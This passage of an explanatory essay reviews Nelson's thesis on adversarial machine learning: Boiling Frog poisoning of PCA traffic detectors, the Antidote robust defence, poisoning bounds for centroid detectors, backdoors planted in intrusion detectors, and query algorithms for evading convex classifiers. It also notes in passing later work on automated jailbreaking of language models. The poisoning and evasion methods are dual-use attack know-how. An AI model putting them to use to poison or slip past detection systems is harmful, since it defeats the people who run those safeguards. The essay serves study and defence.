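4. Remove the chosen direction from the data and search for the next one, until there are enough to span the normal subspace.

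The alarm threshold also had to change. PCA-Grid's residuals include more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict, so the Q-statistic was far too low and would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. Nelson instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For $\beta$ below one half, the threshold is

$$Q_{L,\beta}=\hat c+\hat b\,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

where $\hat c$ is the median of the squared residuals and $\hat b$ is their MAD, suitably rescaled. An attacker therefore cannot raise the threshold much by adding a few very large residuals.

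At any level of chaff, the attacker's success rate against Antidote was about half the rate against PCA. With 10 per cent locally informed chaff, Antidote had the higher AUC for most of the 144 target flows, and where PCA did better, both detectors were nearly perfect. Globally informed chaff, the most damaging kind for PCA, did the least damage to Antidote. Random chaff worked better against Antidote because it shifts roughly half the time slots by the same amount, which makes it hard to tell which half is normal. The MAD also stops protecting against bad data when about half the data is bad. Even so, Nelson found the effect of random chaff small compared with the damage better-informed attackers did to PCA.

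Nelson writes in the introduction that resilience "comes at a price" because Antidote is less effective on clean data, but in the chapter on the experiment he calls the loss insignificant. The results support the later description. Without chaff, Antidote's average AUC is slightly below PCA's, and the two detectors trade missed floods against false alarms in much the same way. With 5 per cent chaff, Antidote already does better. Nelson picked weeks that suited PCA, so the comparison may even overstate the loss.

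The bigger uncertainty is how Antidote would fare against an attacker who knew about it. The globally informed chaff was designed to defeat PCA, and nobody in the study designed chaff to defeat Antidote. Nelson leaves the worst-case attack an open question, though he doubts that any attack could ruin a detector built on robust estimates. His own use of Kerckhoffs' Principle is a reason for caution, as are Koh and colleagues' later attacks on data sanitisation, which succeeded because they took the defences into account.

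### Boiling Frog poisoning

An operator might notice a sudden 10 per cent rise in traffic, so an attacker can start with a little chaff and send more each week. Nelson calls this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Each week, the detector discards any time slot it flags and retrains on the rest. Some chaff gets through and tilts the subspace slightly, which makes the larger amount the next week look less unusual.

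Nelson tested this on simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed so much between weeks that PCA often performed badly even without an attack. The simulation combined regular cycles with random noise and occasional bursts, and its pattern stayed the same from week to week. These conditions were ideal for PCA, so its failure under attack was probably due to the poisoning rather than to changes in normal traffic. However, its trouble with the real data suggests that the detector may have been unreliable in practice even without poisoning.

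Nelson tried weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. The table shows the share of floods that each detector missed.

| Weekly growth | PCA | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | Above 50% after ten weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Above 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

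PCA rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff under the three slowest schedules. Under the fastest, it rejected more at first, but within about a month it was too contaminated to continue rejecting more. Antidote rejected about 9 per cent under the two slowest schedules and a growing share under the two fastest, so the faster attacks lost their effect.

The attacker had to raise average traffic by about 18 per cent to get half of all floods past PCA in a single week. Nelson contrasts this with the schedule of 5 per cent growth a week, which reached the same result in three weeks. But three weeks of 5 per cent growth add up to about 16 per cent, so the main advantage of going slowly is the small change from one week to the next, not the little traffic it saves.

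### Memory and the cost of a slow attack

Slow poisoning looked much harder in Nelson's earlier model, the sphere around the mean of past data. If the sphere starts with 1,000 clean points, an attacker who controls all new data needs at least about 19,100 points to move it three radii. With $N$ clean points and only $T$ retrainings during the attack, the minimum for a shift of $d$ radii is higher:

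$$M\ge N\left[\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)^{-T}-1\right]$$

In the example, ten retrainings would bring the minimum to about 34,400. Nelson showed that dividing the attack points among the retrainings is equivalent to stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a cliff.

The PCA detector lacks the protection that the sphere gets from never dropping old data, because it trains only on the previous week.

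In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analysed a sphere that keeps only a fixed number $n$ of points. If the attacker still controls all the new data, $i$ attack points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. Moving a 1,000-point detector three radii therefore takes 3,000 points instead of about 19,100. The distance grows linearly with the number of attack points if the detector drops its oldest point, and does so on average if it drops a random one. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to each new one, which they had expected to make the attack harder. In simulations the attack still progressed linearly, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

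They then assumed that the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data. Legitimate points keep pulling the centre back, and its expected displacement never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. To move the centre three radii, the attacker would have to supply three-quarters of the data. This is a stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because below that share even unlimited patience doesn't help. However, it holds only while the detector accepts all the legitimate points. As the sphere moves, it may start to reject some of them, which weakens their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the detector stop updating when its false-alarm rate passes a set limit.

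They tested these results using 20 real exploits and web requests recorded at a German research institute. The exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere, and the attacker needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get them accepted. For the most distant exploit, poisoning failed at 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent.

A detector that never drops data is only slightly harder to move such short distances. To move a 1,000-point detector 0.18 radii, an attacker who controls all new data needs about 197 points if the detector keeps all its data and 180 if it drops old points. The exponential bound is reassuring only when the attacker's target is far from normal data.

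### Recent work on poisoned detectors

In the Purdue doctoral thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava examined how many poisoned points an attacker would need to succeed against three other methods, including the one-class support vector machine that Nelson's virus detector used. Bhargava also found that a defender can detect such an attack in progress, but only by making the detector less accurate.

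Gradual poisoning remains a research problem for newer systems. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends further study of attacks that add poisoned data over many learning cycles. Some systems that learn continually keep a replay buffer of old examples that they reuse at every update. Old data protected Nelson's sphere because he assumed they were clean. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that if an attacker gets a bad example into a replay buffer, it can affect every later update.

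In one recent comparison, PCA appeared to tolerate contaminated training data well. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the training data of 11 detectors for a water treatment plant at rates of 1 to 10 per cent. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. PCA's score fell by at most 0.045, while the scores of three methods based on nearest neighbours each fell by more than 0.64.

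Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the data with recorded attacks or random noise, neither designed to tilt PCA's subspace. They also set each detector's threshold on clean, labeled data, which Nelson's detectors did not have. The results therefore show that PCA can tolerate contamination that isn't designed to mislead it, but not that it can resist chaff. A detector based on a robust estimate of how the measurements vary together lost 0.126, more than ordinary PCA, but they had tuned PCA and left the robust method near its default settings.

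An attacker with a narrower aim may need far less data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in neural-network detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data. A backdoor makes a detector misclassify traffic containing a particular trigger pattern. The poisoned detectors performed almost normally on clean traffic, so an operator testing only overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect them.

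## Counting the queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier

The third case study is an Exploratory Integrity attack on a classifier that has finished training. The attacker has an item that the classifier rejects, such as a spam message he wants to send unchanged. He can submit other items to see whether the classifier accepts them. A spammer could do this by opening an account with a public email service and sending drafts to himself. Nelson asks how many of these queries the attacker needs to find an accepted item that is close to the one he wanted.

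### Near-optimal evasion

Nelson describes each item by $D$ numerical features and writes $x^A$ for the item the attacker wants. The cost of any other item $x$ is its distance from $x^A$. Most of the results use a weighted $\ell_1$ cost, which adds up the changes to the separate features:

$$A(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,|x_d-x_d^A|$$

The weight $c_d$ is large for a feature that the attacker is reluctant to change. A spammer can easily replace many words, but he needs to keep the web address of his shop. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any item that the classifier accepts. An attack is near-optimal if it finds an accepted item that costs at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the MAC, so $\epsilon=0.1$ allows up to 10 per cent above the minimum.

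Lowd and Meek posed this problem in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) because earlier work had unrealistically assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. They solved it for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and reject an item if the total passes a threshold. Their attacker starts with a rejected item and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted item. The change that flips the verdict reveals a feature that matters. The attacker then moves close to the boundary and searches along every other feature to estimate its weight. Finally, he returns to $x^A$ and changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost, because with a linear classifier no combination of changes can have a lower cost. If the features are continuous, this method achieves any chosen $\epsilon$ above zero with a polynomial number of queries.

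The problem is harder with yes-or-no features. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a feature can affect the classifier's decision is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. If all changes count equally, an attacker can still evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an item the classifier accepts and repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the classifier still accepts the result.

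In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the result for continuous features to a much larger family of classifiers. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if its rejected region or its accepted region is convex. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier. The family also includes detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, like the one in Nelson's master's thesis, and a bounded form of the PCA detector. It does not include SpamBayes, whose features are all yes-or-no.

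### Searching when the rejected region is convex

With two features and an $\ell_1$ cost, the items that cost no more than $C$ form a diamond around $x^A$. At each of its four corners, only one feature differs from $x^A$. With $D$ features, there are $2D$ corners. If the classifier rejects every corner and the rejected region is convex, it also rejects everything inside the diamond, so the MAC is at least $C$. If it accepts any corner, the MAC is at most $C$. The attacker can therefore use $2D$ queries to determine whether $C$ is a lower or upper bound on the MAC.

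The attacker starts with a lower bound $C^+$ and an upper bound $C^-$ on the MAC. The upper bound can be the cost of any item he already knows the classifier accepts, and Nelson gives a short preliminary search for the lower bound. The main search, which Nelson calls multi-line search, goes as follows.

1. Choose the intermediate cost $C=\sqrt{C^+C^-}$.
2. Submit the corners at cost $C$ one by one, stopping if the classifier accepts one.
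3. If it rejects them all, raise the lower bound to $C$.
4. If it accepts one, reduce the upper bound to $C$ and drop every direction in which it has just rejected a corner. By convexity, it will also reject anything cheaper in those directions.
5. Repeat until $C^-/C^+$ is no more than $1+\epsilon$.

Each round replaces the ratio of the bounds with its square root, so the number of rounds is

$$L_\epsilon=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

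To illustrate this formula with figures that are not Nelson's, suppose the initial bounds differ by a factor of 1,024 and $\epsilon=0.1$. The ratio falls to 32, then to about 5.7, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06, so the search takes seven rounds. With 100 features there are 200 directions, so the attacker needs at most 1,400 queries. For a linear classifier, he can rule out up to half of the directions in advance.

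Nelson's better algorithm, K-step multi-line search, picks one direction and takes $K$ steps of binary search along it before testing the other directions at the new candidate lower bound. If the classifier rejects all of these test points, the attacker has made $K$ steps of progress with one round of tests. If it accepts one, he can permanently drop at least one direction. With $K$ set to $\sqrt{L_\epsilon}$, rounded up, the number of queries grows in proportion to $L_\epsilon+\sqrt{L_\epsilon}\,D$, compared with $L_\epsilon D$ for the plain search.

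How much this saves depends on the classifier. If every test in the example ends in rejection, the plain search takes all 1,400 queries, while the K-step search with $K=3$ takes three rounds of 202, or 606. But Nelson's proof allows for up to 1,402 queries in less favourable cases, so at this accuracy the K-step search has no better guarantee than the plain search. It has a better one when the attacker wants more precision. For $\epsilon=0.00001$, a search takes 20 steps, and the K-step search needs at most 2,010 queries, compared with 4,000 for the plain search.

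No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Nelson proves that near-optimal evasion of this family takes at least $D$ or $L_\epsilon$ queries, whichever is larger. In the example, that is 100 queries. The first limit holds because $D$ or fewer points always lie in a flat slice of the space. An attacker who has seen only rejections at those points cannot tell a classifier that rejects a large region around $x^A$ from one whose rejected region is thin and can be escaped on one side with a small change to $x^A$.

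### When the accepted region is convex

The corner test fails if only the accepted region is convex, because that region can overlap one side of the diamond without containing a corner. Nelson instead uses a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker starts from a known accepted item and takes a random walk through the accepted region, using queries to check that he stays inside it. He averages the points he visits to estimate the region's centre, then cuts the region through that centre and discards the side where every item costs at least as much as the centre. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. He continues until he finds an item below the cost he is testing, or until so little volume remains that such an item almost certainly does not exist.

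This takes about $D$ cuts, each cut needs about $D$ sample points, and each point needs about $D^3$ steps of the walk, for a total on the order of $D^5$ queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, and so efficient by Nelson's definition, but for 100 features it comes to ten billion queries. The sphere and the PCA detector both belong to this case that needs many queries. However, the method assumes only that the region is convex. An attacker who knew that the region was a sphere would need far fewer queries, because $D+1$ points on the surface are normally enough to locate it.

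### Other ways of measuring cost

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the paper, also considered the wider family of $\ell_p$ costs. In the unweighted case these are

$$A_p(x)=\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{D}|x_d-x_d^A|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the cost approaches the largest change to any single feature. The number of queries depends on both the cost and the convex region:

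| Convex region | $p<1$ | $p=1$ | $p>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential in $D$ for close approximations |
| Accepted | Generally hard | About $D^5$ | About $D^5$ |

The exponential case arises because the set of items within a given straight-line distance is a round ball, which has no corners. To show that the classifier accepts nothing inside it, the attacker must surround it with rejected points, and the number he needs grows exponentially with the number of features. For $p=2$, Nelson proves that the attacker needs at least

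$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case, provided that his initial bounds are further apart than a factor of $1+\epsilon$. With 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{37}$. Even to get within a factor of two of the minimum, he would need at least 1.3 million. The 200 axis directions can still guarantee a result only slightly worse than ten times the minimum, because a diamond contains a smaller ball.

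Despite these numbers, choosing a classifier with a convex rejected region may not protect a system, because the cost function depends on the attacker's aims, which the designer cannot choose. The bound also describes the classifier in the family that is hardest to evade, so a particular one may be much easier.

### Evading a classifier without reconstructing it

An attacker who mapped the whole boundary could find the optimal accepted item without further queries, but for convex regions in general, the number of queries needed to map the boundary grows exponentially with $D$. Evasion can take fewer queries because the attacker needs only one near-optimal item. He can stop once a single item is near-optimal for every classifier consistent with the answers he has received, even if those classifiers disagree almost everywhere else.

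Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier of some type from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it from its outputs, whether or not its regions are convex. The two results seem to differ but are compatible because they use different standards of success. Vorobeychik and Li require the copy to agree with the original on nearly all items from the natural distribution. The copy could still be wrong about unusual items, which may include the attacker's best way past a filter. Their result is more worrying for defenders, though, when an attacker needs only a good general picture of the classifier.

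### How well the theory fits real attackers

Nelson assumes that the classifier is fixed and always gives the same truthful answer to the same query. He also assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. Real attackers have to submit actual objects, such as emails, and an email can't contain a word 1.7 times. Even an attacker who knows exactly how a system turns messages into features may struggle to write a message that produces the values he wants.

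The cost function is another simplification. When the rejected region is convex, the $\ell_1$ search ends with an item that differs from the original in one feature, perhaps by a very large amount. A message that repeats one word thousands of times might be useless to a spammer. Weights can express some of the attacker's preferences, and he can leave any feature he must not change out of the search. But if he does not care how much a feature changes, its weight is zero, the diamond extends without limit in that direction, and the guarantee no longer holds.

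Polynomial growth in the number of queries may also be too much. A spam filter that counts words can have hundreds of thousands of features, and the lower bound rules out near-optimal evasion with fewer queries than features. But a real attacker rarely needs a near-optimal item, only one with an acceptable cost, and he may find it long before he could prove that no item has a much lower cost. Nelson therefore suggests asking how far an attacker can reduce his cost with a fixed number of queries.

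Later researchers have measured attacks on neural networks similarly, by the number of queries they need. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, starts with an image that the network already misclassifies. It makes small random moves along the boundary towards the original image and keeps those that leave the image misclassified. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses yes-or-no answers near the boundary to estimate which way to move, and so needs fewer queries. The NIST taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues published in 2025 lists both as decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. According to the taxonomy, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

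That is far below Nelson's lower bound for guaranteeing a near-optimal result. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so even the easiest case in his theory would take at least that many queries. The newer attacks are consistent with the bound because they do not offer that guarantee, and the regions of a neural network need not be convex. But they suggest that a large lower bound is weak evidence of security. Nelson later co-wrote research on automated jailbreaking of language models, which means getting them to produce output that their safeguards should prevent.

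### Defences against probing

A defender can make evasion harder by returning only the classifier's verdict and hiding its numerical score. If the score is a linear function of the features, an attacker who sees it can reconstruct the function exactly with $D+1$ queries. In the earlier example, that would be 101 queries instead of as many as 1,400. Hiding the score doesn't prevent the attacks in Nelson's chapter, however, because they all work with verdicts alone.

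The defender might also notice the probing. Nelson's searches are conspicuous because their queries surround the item the attacker wants, so the defender can easily infer what it is. Lowd and Meek's method is less conspicuous because it does not use that item until the end. A defender who recognises the queries could answer them falsely, but would also give wrong answers to legitimate users whose items resembled them. An attacker could exploit this by provoking the defender into rejecting legitimate items. Retraining on suspected queries carries a similar risk. If the defender labels them all as harmful, including those the classifier accepts, the classifier may begin to reject ordinary items, as SpamBayes did after the dictionary attack.

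Randomised answers are another possibility. Biggio and colleagues had recommended them in 2010, and Nelson agrees that each query then gives the attacker less information. However, he did not know of any proof that evasion would take more queries. Vorobeychik and Li later studied a defender who chooses at random between two classifiers for each item. If the defender uses the first with probability $p$ and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of items, the attacker's best imitation has an error rate of

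$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p)$$

The defence therefore works only to the extent that the classifiers disagree, and whenever they disagree, one is wrong. If each is wrong on 2 per cent of items, they disagree on at most 4 per cent, and the attacker's error cannot exceed 2 per cent. In experiments with Enron email, randomisation made imitation less accurate, but the benefit shrank as the defender trained on more data and the two classifiers became more alike. Vorobeychik and Li found that in most of their models the defender should either choose between the classifiers with equal probability, which suits targeted attacks, or always use the better one, which is usually best when attacks are indiscriminate.

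It is also easy to overestimate how well randomisation works. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco-Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) point out that existing attacks are poorly suited to random mixtures, so a mixture that withstands them may still be vulnerable. They designed a new attack for mixtures, with theoretical guarantees for binary linear classifiers.

### The open problems

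Nelson ends the thesis with a list of 19 open questions, twelve of them about evasion. Many of the twelve had already appeared in *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues. Some are mathematical, such as how to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds and how to replace the random walk with a method that always succeeds. Others concern which classifiers outside the convex family an attacker can evade efficiently. An attacker certainly cannot do this for all of them. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier with yes-or-no features that accepts only two items. An attacker who knows the less desirable one can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. Nelson was particularly interested in support vector machines, which can have non-convex regions but also have a lot of structure that an attacker might use.

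The final chapter discusses secure learning in general and returns to how much a defender can keep secret. Despite his commitment to Kerckhoffs' Principle, Nelson thinks it may be practical to hide a system's settings, or to change its features during an attack. But he doubts how much protection this would give, since attackers may be able to infer what they need from queries. He also calls for research on insiders, who could change training labels or add data directly, bypassing a defence such as RONI. An insider might also know the wording of an expected email, which would make the focused attack on SpamBayes easier.

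Nelson sees promise in three approaches to defence. Game-theoretic classifiers anticipate how a rational attacker would disguise an item, but they can rely too much on that prediction. A classifier by Dalvi and colleagues treats some suspicious items as harmless because a rational attacker would have altered them, so an attacker can evade it by leaving such items unchanged. Robust statistics had worked well in Antidote, but few learning systems used it at the time. The third approach is to combine experts, but Nelson leaves open how to design a set that does not fail all at once. He considers none of the three a complete solution, and regards combining them, or finding something better, as the field's most important challenge.
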